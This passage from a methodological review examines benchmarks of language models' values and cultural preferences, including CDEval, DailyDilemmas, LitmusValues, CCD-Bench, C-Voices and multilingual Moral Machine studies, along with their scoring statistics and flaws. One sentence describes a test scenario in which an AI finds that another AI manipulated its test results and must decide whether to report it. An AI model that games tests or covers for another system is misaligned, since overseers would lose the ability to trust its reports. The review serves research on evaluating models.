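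CDEval also shows why a scoring rule should be set in advance. It gives more weight to the question styles in which a model's answers changed least when the options swapped places, and it calculates these weights separately for each model. Qwen-chat-7B's score therefore rests almost entirely on the letter style (a weight of 0.999), while ChatGLM2-6B's rests on the style that asks the model to repeat the option (0.992). This weighting reduces noise within each model, but Didenko and colleagues point out that different models in effect took different tests.

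A pole share near 0.5 is especially hard to read. Here are three invented models that answer ten dilemmas about work and ten about family, with self-direction as the counted pole:

| Model | Behaviour | Work | Family | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Picks each option in half the runs of every dilemma | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | Always picks self-direction at work and never in the family | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
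| R | Always picks the option listed first, with both orders tested equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

P is indifferent, Q has firm rules, and R isn't responding to values at all. Reporting the score by topic identifies Q. GPT-4 showed a milder version of Q's pattern on CDEval. Its average for uncertainty avoidance, a preference for the predictable, was 0.40, but it scored 0.27 on family items and 0.59 on wellness items. The average alone doesn't show that GPT-4 was cautious about health and fairly relaxed about family matters.

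Scherrer and colleagues' method can separate P from R. For each form of the question it calculates the entropy of the answers:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers for one option. H is 1 for an even split, about 0.72 for a split of 80 to 20, and 0 if the answer never changes. P has an average entropy of 1, while R has 0 because it always gives the same answer to a given form. A second statistic measures how closely the answers to each form match the average over all forms. It is 1 for P, whose answers are the same mixture in every form, and 0 for R, whose answers reverse with the order. Few studies report anything like these two statistics alongside the pole share, although both can be computed from the same answers.

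### Values selected minus values neglected

Pole share can be calculated only for items with one value on each side. Everyday problems rarely have that structure, and DailyDilemmas allows several values on each side. GPT-4 wrote more than 50,000 dilemmas from short descriptions of everyday actions. It also described what could go wrong with each choice and listed the people involved and the values that would influence them. Chiu and colleagues kept the 301 values that appeared in at least 100 dilemmas and sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics.

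When a model chooses between two actions, every value attached to the chosen action gains a point and every value attached to the other loses one. In one dilemma from *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. If the model chooses disclosure, honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love each gain a point, while self, independence and privacy each lose one. The researchers then divide each value's total by the number of times that value appears, so that common values don't dominate.

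Suppose honesty appears in 20 dilemmas and the model takes the honest action in 13. Honesty scores 13 − 7 = 6, or 30% of 20. Suppose courage also appears in ten of those dilemmas, always on the honest side, and the model takes that side in eight of them. Courage scores 8 − 2 = 6, or 60% of 10. It looks twice as strong as honesty, even if it never influenced a choice. Adding more dilemmas doesn't help if the same values keep appearing together. The test writer has to separate them by including some dilemmas in which honesty takes courage and others in which it doesn't.

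The percentages can also make models seem to disagree more than they do. Mixtral-8x7B scored −9.7% on truthfulness, which means it took the truthful side about 45% of the time, while GPT-4-turbo scored +9.4%, or about 55% of the time. Both models were nearly even, with a difference of about ten percentage points between them.

Chiu and colleagues grouped the values under five theories, including the dimensions of the World Values Survey. All six models they tested, which also included Llama-3-70B and Claude-3-haiku, favoured self-expression over survival, as models of the same period had in questionnaires. The six models differed on traditional versus secular-rational values.

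The score ignores which values a value was paired with, so a value can look strong because most of its opponents were weak. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, corrected for this by calculating a value's win rate against each opponent and then averaging those rates. If a value wins 90 of 100 contests against its first opponent, 5 of 10 against its second and 1 of 10 against its third, it has won 80% of all contests, but the average of its three win rates is 50%.

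### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which chess players use, also take the opponent into account. Each value starts with the same rating. Before a contest between values A and B, a formula predicts A's chance of winning from their ratings, and the result then moves both ratings:

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

new R(A) = R(A) + K × (result − E(A))

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one contest can move a rating. Suppose privacy, care and truthfulness all start at 1,000 and K is 32.

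| Contest | Privacy | Care | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Privacy beats care | 1,016 | 984 | 1,000 |
| Privacy beats truthfulness | 1,031 | 984 | 985 |
| Care beats privacy | 1,013 | 1,002 | 985 |

Care gains 18 points in the last contest, more than privacy gained in either of its wins, because it beat a higher-rated opponent. It also ends up above truthfulness, although the two were never compared. Elo is therefore practical for incomplete data, but it assumes that a value which beats a strong opponent will also beat a weaker one. A model's choices may not follow that pattern. If privacy always beats care, care always beats truthfulness, and truthfulness always beats privacy, all three end up with nearly the same rating, as they would if the model chose at random. The order of the contests also affects the ratings, so researchers often recalculate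 them on many resampled sets of contests and average the results.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LitmusValues, a scoring method based on such contests. Its 16 kinds of value, such as privacy, care and truthfulness, come from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. To create the companion set of dilemmas, AIRiskDilemmas, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn each of 1,040 short yes-or-no questions about AI behaviour into ten detailed situations, then sampled 3,000 for testing. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

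The researchers tested more than 20 models. The flagship models of early 2025 all ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. They differed on care, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked in the top three but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked tenth or eleventh. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed how it ranked the values.

Some of the ratings also correlated with behaviour outside the dilemmas. Across 28 models, those with higher ratings for privacy tended to resist harmful requests better on a separate test, HarmBench (a correlation of 0.51), while those with higher ratings for care tended to resist them less well (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had statistically significant correlations, whereas chance alone would produce about one. This is better evidence than most value tests can offer, although many of the models came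 from the same few families, so they were not really independent cases.

AIRiskDilemmas shares two weaknesses with DailyDilemmas. An action can carry several values, so a value can still win because the model favored others attached to the same action. The choice is also always between acting and not acting, so a model that tends to hold back will seem to prefer whichever values were assigned to not acting.

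Ranks are also limited because one value can gain points only when another loses them, so no model can rate all 16 values highly. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They describe priorities within one model, and Okada and colleagues warn against using them to compare respondents. If care ranks third for one model and eleventh for another, the second may value care just as much but hold other values more strongly. Okada and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a statistical model that treats each choice as a comparison between the underlying strengths of two values and estimates those strengths on a common scale.

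LitmusValues and its dilemmas remain in use. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran an Elo ranking over 10,399 of the dilemmas. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) combined AIRiskDilemmas, DailyDilemmas and MoralChoice in a comparison of several tests.

### Stated and revealed rankings

Chiu and colleagues also asked two models about the 16 values directly, with questions such as which of two values is more important to uphold. They compared the stated ranking from these answers with the revealed ranking from the dilemmas. They measured the consistency of each ranking with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

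| Model | Consistency of stated ranking, across five wordings | Consistency of revealed ranking, across five settings | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.550 | 0.762 | −0.318 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.692 | −0.115 |

The mismatch is clearest for privacy, which came 14th in both models' stated rankings and first in their choices. Unclear terms don't seem to explain the mismatch, because adding definitions of the values hardly changed the stated rankings. Although the correlations are negative, it is safer to read the two rankings as unrelated than as opposed. With only 16 values, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction before it is clearly different from chance.

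Chiu and colleagues conclude that revealed preferences are more reliable than stated ones, but their comparison isn't quite fair. They varied the wording of the direct questions, but for the dilemmas they kept the instructions the same and varied the setting, such as healthcare or education. Changing the instructions might have changed the revealed ranking just as much. Privacy could also have ranked first because the models were trained to avoid misconduct. Privacy violation is one of the risky behaviours that the dilemmas cover, so a model trained this way would often choose the option that protects privacy, whatever else was at stake.

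A later study, *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), suggests that forcing a choice causes part of the mismatch. The researchers repeated the comparison on 24 models, but in some conditions also allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". On the direct questions, models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. The researchers then built the stated ranking only from the questions on which a model took a side. For Llama-3.1-405B, this raised the correlation with its forced choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Most of the apparent contradiction had come from questions on which the model had no firm preference but had to choose.

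When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models gave them most of the time. This left too few real choices to build a ranking from, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. In the earlier CDEval study, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 60 questions without the options, and about five sixths of its answers discussed both sides without favoring either. A forced choice can therefore reveal a preference that would not appear in an open answer, but it can also create one. Researchers could tell the two apart more easily if they ran each item with and without a forced choice and reported how often the model declined to choose.

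Newer models still answer questionnaires and dilemmas differently. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared ten models' answers to the PVQ-40 questionnaire with their written responses to value conflicts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All ten gave benevolence and tradition higher priority in the conflicts than on the questionnaire, and nine gave power and conformity lower priority. Some of this difference may come from the scenarios themselves, since a story about a family custom gives a model more reason to discuss tradition than a questionnaire does.

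### When a model writes the dilemmas

Models wrote most of the items in all four instruments. The obvious worry is that a writer model's idea of a normal family, a reasonable boss or a hard choice ends up in the test. Each team had people check something, but not the same thing:

| Items | Writer | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice, clear | GPT-4 | Three annotators per scenario judged whether one action was clearly better |
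| MoralChoice, ambiguous | The researchers (100 scenarios), then text-davinci-003 | The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios |
| CDEval | GPT-4 | Research students judged realism and whether the options contrasted |
| DailyDilemmas | GPT-4 | The researchers compared 90 dilemmas with 30 Reddit posts |
| AIRiskDilemmas | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two annotators per dilemma judged the value labels of 150 dilemmas |

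Annotators for AIRiskDilemmas rated how well each value label supported its action, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5. This suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally attached the right values. The ratings don't show that both actions are legitimate, or that people outside the United States, where all the annotators lived, would read the actions the same way. The researchers also warn that the values they use may lean toward Western frameworks.

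To test whether the dilemmas were realistic, Chiu and colleagues compared DailyDilemmas with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each post, they picked the three most similar items in the dataset, and they judged about half of these to be truly similar to the post. The forum's users don't represent people in general, but the result suggests that GPT-4 generated problems that people actually have.

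Checking existing items cannot reveal the dilemmas that the writer missed. DailyDilemmas contains more dilemmas about survival and self-expression than about tradition and secular values, which suggests that GPT-4 more readily generated dilemmas about personal well-being than about religion or authority. *D2VBench* (2026), a set of 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, makes a different criticism, that most items in earlier sets have little ambiguity and only one conflict of values.

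The way GPT-4 wrote CDEval's items could distort absolute scores much more than comparisons between models. If two models answer the same items and one picks the hierarchical option twice as often, the models differ, whoever wrote the items. But most models' lean toward low power distance may only show that GPT-4 wrote the hierarchical options in a way that made them unappealing. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested on these items.

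*C-VARC* (2025), a collection of Chinese value rules, compared dilemmas written by Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and found that people agreed most with those from Qwen2.5-72B. It also added a third option that followed neither of the two conflicting rules, which can reveal whether a model is choosing carelessly.

Another remedy is to use real dilemmas. Chen and colleagues collected 5,728 from four Reddit advice forums, each with two options. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option, and two of the researchers accepted 92% of a sample of 800 labels. In every forum, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash all favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. If that pattern holds for Lena, they would tend to choose the city for her. The result can't be due to GPT-4o inventing the dilemmas, since real people wrote them, but it could still be due to how GPT-4o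 labelled the options. The posts are also in English and come from people who chose to ask strangers on Reddit, so the study can't show whether the preference is Western or whether most people anywhere would give the same advice. To find out, researchers need answers to the same dilemmas from people in several countries.

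## Dilemmas built around conflicts between cultures

A general value dilemma can show that a model prefers self-direction to tradition, but researchers need country scores from a separate survey to connect that preference with a culture. Some researchers instead build culture into the test. One approach is to write each option to represent a cultural tradition, which assumes that one answer can represent a culture. Another is to pose the same dilemma in several languages and compare the model's choices with those of each language's speakers, which assumes that a language can represent a culture.

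### Ten answers to one dilemma

Rahman and Salam (2026) took the first approach in *CCD-Bench*. They started with the questions in CDEval and kept 2,204 open-ended ones that might draw different advice in different cultures. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then wrote a one-sentence answer to each question for each of the GLOBE project's ten clusters of countries. They gave it descriptions of the clusters based on GLOBE and told it not to mention any culture in the answers. They then removed 22 questions whose answers were too alike, which left 2,182 dilemmas in seven domains: arts, education, family, wellness, work, science and lifestyle.

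In Lena's case, one answer might be to take the job and agree with her father on how to staff the shop. Another might be to stay because the family comes first. The tested model would get ten such answers without labels, choose one and justify its choice. It would be invited to refer to GLOBE's nine cultural dimensions.

Rahman and Salam tested 17 widely used models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, but no specialised reasoning models. All the prompts were in English. A model with no preference would choose each cluster's answer 10% of the time.

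| Cluster | Average share of choices |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

The other four clusters (Latin Europe, Latin America, Southern Asia and Confucian Asia) averaged about 8% each. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's command-r to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Models from the same developer tended to make similar choices, but models from the same country did not. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, for example, fell into different groups.

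Rahman and Salam describe the models' worldview as Western-centric. This description fits the top two clusters better than the rest of the table, since answers written for Sub-Saharan Africa did slightly better than those written for the English-speaking countries.

The models' justifications most often cited loyalty to family or group (38%), performance (37%), planning for the future (35%) and collective action by institutions (34%). They rarely cited gender equality (6%) or assertiveness (5%). About 88% cited at least two dimensions, but this is weak evidence that the models weighed several values, because the models had been invited to use these terms and the most common pair, planning and performance, hardly conflict. The models also gave the justifications along with their choices, so the justifications don't show what caused the choices.

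### How large are the differences?

To judge whether the domain or the order of the answers mattered, the researchers used a statistic called Cramér's V. It is 0 when choices are spread exactly as expected and 1 when they depart from that as far as possible. For ten positions on a list, the calculation is:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √(χ² / (9 × number of choices))

Suppose a model makes 1,000 choices and picks the first answer 190 times and each of the other nine 90 times. The expected count is 100 for each, so χ² is 81 + 9 = 90, and V is √(90 / 9,000) = 0.1. Rahman and Salam follow the convention that a V below 0.1 is negligible. This example is right at that cutoff, even though the model picks the first answer nearly twice as often as expected.

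For the effect of position, V ranged from 0.051 for the Nordic answers to 0.088 for the Eastern European ones. Although these values are small, the chosen Eastern European answers were listed first 15.5% of the time and eighth only 6.4% of the time. The totals are still fair because the researchers placed every cluster's answers in each position about equally often.

For the effect of domain, they report a V of 0.12, which is small. Their χ² of 256.7 over about 37,000 choices would give a smaller value, about 0.03. The Nordic answer came first in all seven domains, so the preference is not limited to one subject. Its share ranged from 15.6% for lifestyle to 23.9% for family. But the same formula applied to the cluster shares gives only about 0.13, so by this convention the overall preference for some clusters is small too. The preference is consistent across models, but most of their choices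 still went to clusters other than the Nordic one.

### What an answer written for a culture represents

The answers in CCD-Bench are closer to a textbook summary of each cultural cluster than to what people in that cluster would say. They are based on averages from GLOBE's surveys of managers. OpenAI's o3 also wrote all ten answers at once and was instructed to make them different, which may have exaggerated the differences between clusters. Chae and colleagues found that models overstate differences between countries even without such an instruction.

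Five reviewers and a meta-reviewer checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its cluster. Six people are unlikely to include someone from each of the ten clusters. The check is also weak because people in Cairo could find an answer reasonable even if few of them would give it.

Models may also have chosen the Nordic answers for reasons unrelated to Nordic culture. Rahman and Salam associate these answers with egalitarian solutions based on consensus, which often give both sides something. Andric's pilot models always chose the balanced option when they had one. If the Nordic answer to Lena's dilemma is the only one that satisfies both her and her father, a model may choose it because it is a compromise. Researchers could check this by writing a compromise for every cluster, or by having people rate the answers for balance and comparing only those with similar ratings.

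Even a carefully written answer cannot represent everyone in a culture. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants picked situations they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to be judged differently elsewhere. They then said which values should take priority and how they would respond.

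People sometimes gave similar answers for different reasons. Two people might both tell Lena to stay, one out of respect for her father and the other because a family business is safer than a new job. So a model that chooses the same answer as a culture's members may not share their priorities. Yao and colleagues also found that models imitating members of these communities varied less than the real people did and reflected some subgroups more than others. The answer a model gives for a culture may well represent only part of that culture.

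The study's screening may also have removed conflicts that models fail to recognise. Models screened the situations before participants saw them, and one step removed those on which the models gave similar responses when imitating different cultures.

### Chinese values and their temptations

Researchers can also test for the values of a single country. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, built a set of dilemmas called C-Voices around 12 "Chinese Social Values":

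- **National:** prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony.
- **Societal:** freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law.
- **Personal:** patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness.

The researchers describe this list as rooted in Chinese culture. The Chinese Communist Party promotes the same list as "core socialist values", and the topics of the dilemmas come from the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*. A high score therefore shows agreement with an official account of Chinese values, which may differ from the priorities of people in China.

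For each value, the researchers selected motives that could lead someone to act against it, partly by drawing on opposing values in Schwartz's theory. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp then wrote a situation with one action that upholds the value and one that follows the opposing motive. Two reviewers independently checked each of the 19,200 drafts, and the researchers kept the 14,400 that both approved. They translated these from Chinese into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

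A dilemma that sets a value against a temptation is less neutral than one that sets two good things against each other. C-Voices sets equality against nepotism or racial superiority, justice against trading money for power, and dedication against laziness in government. Few of these are contrastive items, because one side is plainly worse. A model that refuses to give a cousin a job may only have learned that nepotism is wrong, which people in many other countries also believe. A better test of Chinese priorities would set two of the 12 values against each other, such as harmony against freedom. Some C-Voices pairs come closer, including the rule of law against "breakthrough and innovation".

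The researchers scored the models in two ways. In the first, a model sees the situation and only the action that upholds the value, and rates from 0 to 4 how closely it resembles what the model would do. The instructions tell it to answer as an AI assistant and to ignore which answer is socially correct. This is closer to a questionnaire than to a forced choice. The average ratings, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, were:

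| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

No model's rating is highest in the Chinese column, which suggests that asking in Chinese did not bring out Chinese values. Mistral-7B's rating was lowest in Chinese, perhaps because its developers trained it mainly on English text and it understands Chinese less well.

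In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to approve resorts that would bring economic growth but could damage wildlife habitats. Approval counts as support for freedom because it lets local governments make their own decisions. Mistral-7B rated approval 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. In Chinese, it explained that protecting nature matters more, so the low score may reflect concern for wildlife rather than opposition to freedom.

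The second score is the probability that a model chooses the action that upholds the value over the alternative. For Qwen3-8B this was only about 62%. (The table labels these figures as ratings, but the text describes them as choice probabilities.) Qwen3-8B thus rated the approved actions very highly but chose them much less reliably when the alternative was also presented. The small differences between languages in its ratings also almost disappeared, with the choice probability differing by just one percentage point across the four languages.

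Xu and colleagues then looked for the values in the models' internal activations. For each value, they averaged the activations separately for actions that upheld it and actions that did not, and used the difference between the averages to classify new examples. The classifications were correct 84% of the time on average, and at least 75% of the time for every value. Adding the differences found in Chinese to a model's activations also raised its ratings in the other languages, which suggests that the languages share some of these patterns. But the patterns may separate decent from selfish behaviour in general, because the dilemmas usually contrast the two.

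### The Moral Machine in many languages

The second approach poses one dilemma in many languages. It began with an unusually large set of human answers for comparison, from the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. In one item, reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well models simulate people, the car can kill a woman, a boy and a girl on a crossing, or swerve and kill the woman and elderly couple inside it. The experiment collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants were volunteers who had found the website, so they do not represent their countries' populations.

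The scenarios vary nine factors, including age, sex, social status and the number of people. Researchers measure each factor's effect by how much it changes a character's chance of being spared. If young characters are spared in 70% of scenarios and old ones in 40%, the effect of youth is 0.3.

In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) gave 6,500 of these scenarios to 12 models in the website's ten languages. They excluded five models, including all three versions of Llama 2, because most or all of their answers were unusable. Three others chose more or less at random. None of the remaining four (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3) reproduced the cultural differences found among people.

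The typical difference between a model's nine effects and the human ones was smallest for Gemini 1.0 Pro, at 0.299, but the models that chose at random were almost as close, at 0.319 to 0.336. Llama 3 70B was by far the furthest, at 0.672. It preferred saving fewer people to saving more, pets to humans, and people of low status to those of high status.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. They wrote 460 scenarios based on the Moral Machine, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented the options in both orders. They calculated a pole share for each of six factors, such as humans over pets, and measured the distance between the models' six shares and those of humans. Only three of the 19 models (Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B) had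 a distance below 0.6, where the maximum is 2.45.

The wording of the prompt may explain the contradiction. In the study by Vida and colleagues, a model had to answer "1" or "2", and each option described who would be killed. If Llama 3 70B instead picked the group to save, the researchers would have recorded its preferences backwards. The numbers fit this explanation. A model with no preferences scores about 0.33, so one whose preferences are the exact opposite of people's should score about twice that, or 0.66. The match is imperfect because Llama 3 70B showed little preference about age, and neither study tested this explanation. Jin and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by ending their prompt with "it should save".

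Jin and colleagues also found that GPT-4o Mini differed greatly from people because its preferences were too extreme. For example, it saved humans over pets every time, while people sometimes chose the pets. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar exaggeration in an earlier English-language study by Takemoto. In Jin and colleagues' study, the temperature setting of 0 probably contributed, because it hides how slight a preference is.

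Later replications have tested more models but studied culture less. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 52 models in which larger ones were closer to the combined human results. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 scenarios and also compared models with a worldwide human average, which can't show which culture a model resembles.

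Using languages to represent cultures also requires rough approximations. Vida and colleagues counted Portuguese as Western because most of the countries where it is an official language fell into the experiment's Western group. Spanish was the only language in their Southern group. Jin and colleagues combined the results for a country's languages, weighting each by its number of speakers, but their translations did not distinguish American from British English. *CrossCult-KIBench* (2026), which pairs English, Chinese and Arabic with one cultural setting each, warns that people who share a language need not share a norm. The same caution applies to GYROval's paired English and Russian dilemmas.

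### Comparing models with people on the same items

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by collecting human judgments in each language. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on UniMoral, a set of dilemmas that speakers of six languages judged in their own language. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how well each model matched the speakers' majority choice.

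| Language | F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation errors can't explain these differences, because the judgments came from speakers of each language. The models may share more values with English speakers, but they may also understand Hindi and Arabic less well. The Hindi speakers could also have disagreed more among themselves, which would make their majority judgment harder to predict. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test how well the models understand each language and report how often the speakers agreed with one another.

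People from the same culture can disagree substantially. The study *Whose Norms?* used situations in which a country's documented norm conflicts with a personal preference. At an Indian dinner, for example, a guest could wait for the host or start while the food is hot. When people in five countries judged such situations, they agreed with each other least about those set in their own culture. Models could often match the majority's choice but were poor at predicting how divided people were, with a correlation of 0.24 at best.

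CCD-Bench has no human answers of this kind, so it shows which of the ten answers a model prefers by default but not whether people in the Nordic countries would prefer the same one. Researchers could find out by giving the unlabelled answers to people in Sweden and Egypt. If Swedes chose the "Nordic" answer no more often than Egyptians did, the models' preference for it would reveal little about Nordic culture.

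## Scenario tasks that ask for advice or a judgment

Employers and universities often give applicants a situational judgment test. The applicant reads about a realistic problem, such as a colleague who keeps missing deadlines, and picks the most suitable of several responses. Yost, Jain and colleagues explain in *Measure what Matters* (2025) that these tests are good at predicting how people later perform. They also built a test for language models based on police work. Experts wrote 20 scenarios, each with six reasonable responses that reflect different personality traits, and a model then produced variations.

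Researchers who study values have adapted the format in several ways. They can ask a model to advise Lena, judge whether she was wrong to leave, or write to her father as Lena. Advice shows what a model would encourage a user to do, and a judgment shows what conduct it accepts in other people. The role-played letter mostly tests social skill. A model's answers can differ across these tasks. In GYROval, Didenko and colleagues found a difference between judging others and acting.

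*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the more careful advice tests. The test covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, which are not cultural values, but its method would work for those too. The researchers took statements from psychological questionnaires and reworded each as a tendency in giving advice. A model then wrote situations with one action that fits the statement and one that opposes it. Three people checked every situation, and ten others said which action they preferred. The final set has 2,262 situations. In one, a manager who is terrified of layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Nine of the ten people advised hiding the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it.

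The researchers gave the situations to 25 models and collected 20 written answers to each situation from every model at temperature 1. Even where people split about evenly, a typical model recommended the same action more than 90% of the time. One person asked 20 times might also keep repeating the same advice, so a fairer comparison takes one answer from each of ten models from different families. On average, at least 83% of those answers recommended the same action, whereas the more common side in ten coin flips would account for about 62% of them. A user who asks another chatbot for a second opinion will therefore often get the same advice. The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, so the figures don't show how often a model would otherwise have hedged.

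### Turning advice into a number

Suppose a model writes to Lena: "It's your life, and this job sounds exciting. But your father may be counting on you, so could you help him find someone for the shop before you go?" A researcher has to turn this reply into data. People can read a few hundred such replies, but most large studies use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's text using a written rubric.

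With the easiest rubric, the grader labels which of two actions the reply recommends. Lena's reply, for example, recommends taking the job. Taubenfeld and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to label replies this way, with a third label for replies that took no side. Its labels matched their own on all 100 replies they checked, but its error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Rating a reply on a scale is harder. If 1 means strongly collectivist and 5 strongly individualist, the reply to Lena could get a 4 because it recommends that she go to the city, or a 3 because it takes her father's needs seriously. Two careful judges can disagree unless the rubric specifies whether to score the recommended action or the reasons for it. A judge may also share the assumptions of the model it scores and treat "it's your life" as neutral common sense.

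A second judge corrects only the errors that it doesn't share with the first. Yost and colleagues had people, a GPT model and a Claude model rate 55 invented police officers on qualities such as realism. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Overall, kappa was 0.87 between the two models but only 0.55 between the GPT model and people. Kappa can look too low when nearly all ratings are high, but the raw differences show the same pattern. The GPT model's ratings differed from people's by 0.47 points on average, and from the Claude model's by 0.24. Agreement between model judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

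### Ten dilemmas for users in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, the April 2026 audit of individualism and collectivism, relies on ratings of this kind. It put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0. Each is a short first-person account that ends by asking what to do. The user is considering whether to:

- quit a degree that the parents chose and paid for;
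- give up a career after marriage, as the husband expects;
- object to a manager's bad decision;
- accept a match that the family has arranged;
- leave an unhappy marriage despite young children;
- move abroad as the eldest child of ageing parents;
- see a therapist although the family considers it shameful;
- miss a religious event for a professional one;
- question a doctor's treatment;
- report a relative who is harming people.

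The ten countries were Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan. For the United States, the models received each dilemma in English with no country named. For the other nine, they received it in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. This makes 28 versions of ten dilemmas for three models, or 840 responses. (The audit gives the number of languages as seven, but its tables list nine.)

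Two model judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated every response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit averaged the two ratings and subtracted a score for the user's country, based on a related World Values Survey question. A positive difference is supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than the country's people.

The average gap was +0.76. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and +0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among countries, Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85, and Japan was the only one with a negative gap, at −0.43. By topic, the gap was +1.85 for the wife's career and about +1.8 for the arranged marriage, but −0.26 for the bad manager, where the models tended to advise caution. The audit concludes that the models give Western-style advice to people whose societies put family and community first, and that they treat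 Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype.

### What the gap measures

Subtracting one score from another makes sense only if both use the same scale. The audit reports converting survey answers to a scale from 1 to 5 using the two ends of each question's answer scale. Under that formula, a country could score exactly 5 only if all its respondents gave the same extreme answer. Yet on the question the audit labels "authority", China scores 1.00 and Mexico 5.00. More likely, the audit used the lowest and highest national averages as the ends of the scale. If so, two countries averaging 2.0 and 2.4 on a four-point question could end up at 1 and 5. A survey score of 3 would then mean only "halfway between the extreme countries", whereas a judge's 3 means that the advice was balanced.

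The effect on the results is large. These averages come from the audit's own tables:

| Country | Advice, rated by the judges | Survey score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The gaps for Nigeria and Japan differ by about 2.3 points, but the advice differs by only 0.23, so nearly all of the contrast comes from the survey scores. Japanese users did get slightly more collectivist advice than Nigerian users, which is some evidence of a stereotype, but much weaker than the reversed sign suggests. The audit also names India as having the second-largest gap, but by the same calculation the gaps for Russia and China (about +1.2 each) and Brazil (about +0.9) are larger.

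The survey questions themselves are an even bigger problem. Four of the five question numbers in the audit don't match their labels in the World Values Survey's questionnaire for that wave:

| Question | The audit's label | What the survey asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | The importance of religion in one's life |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
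| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
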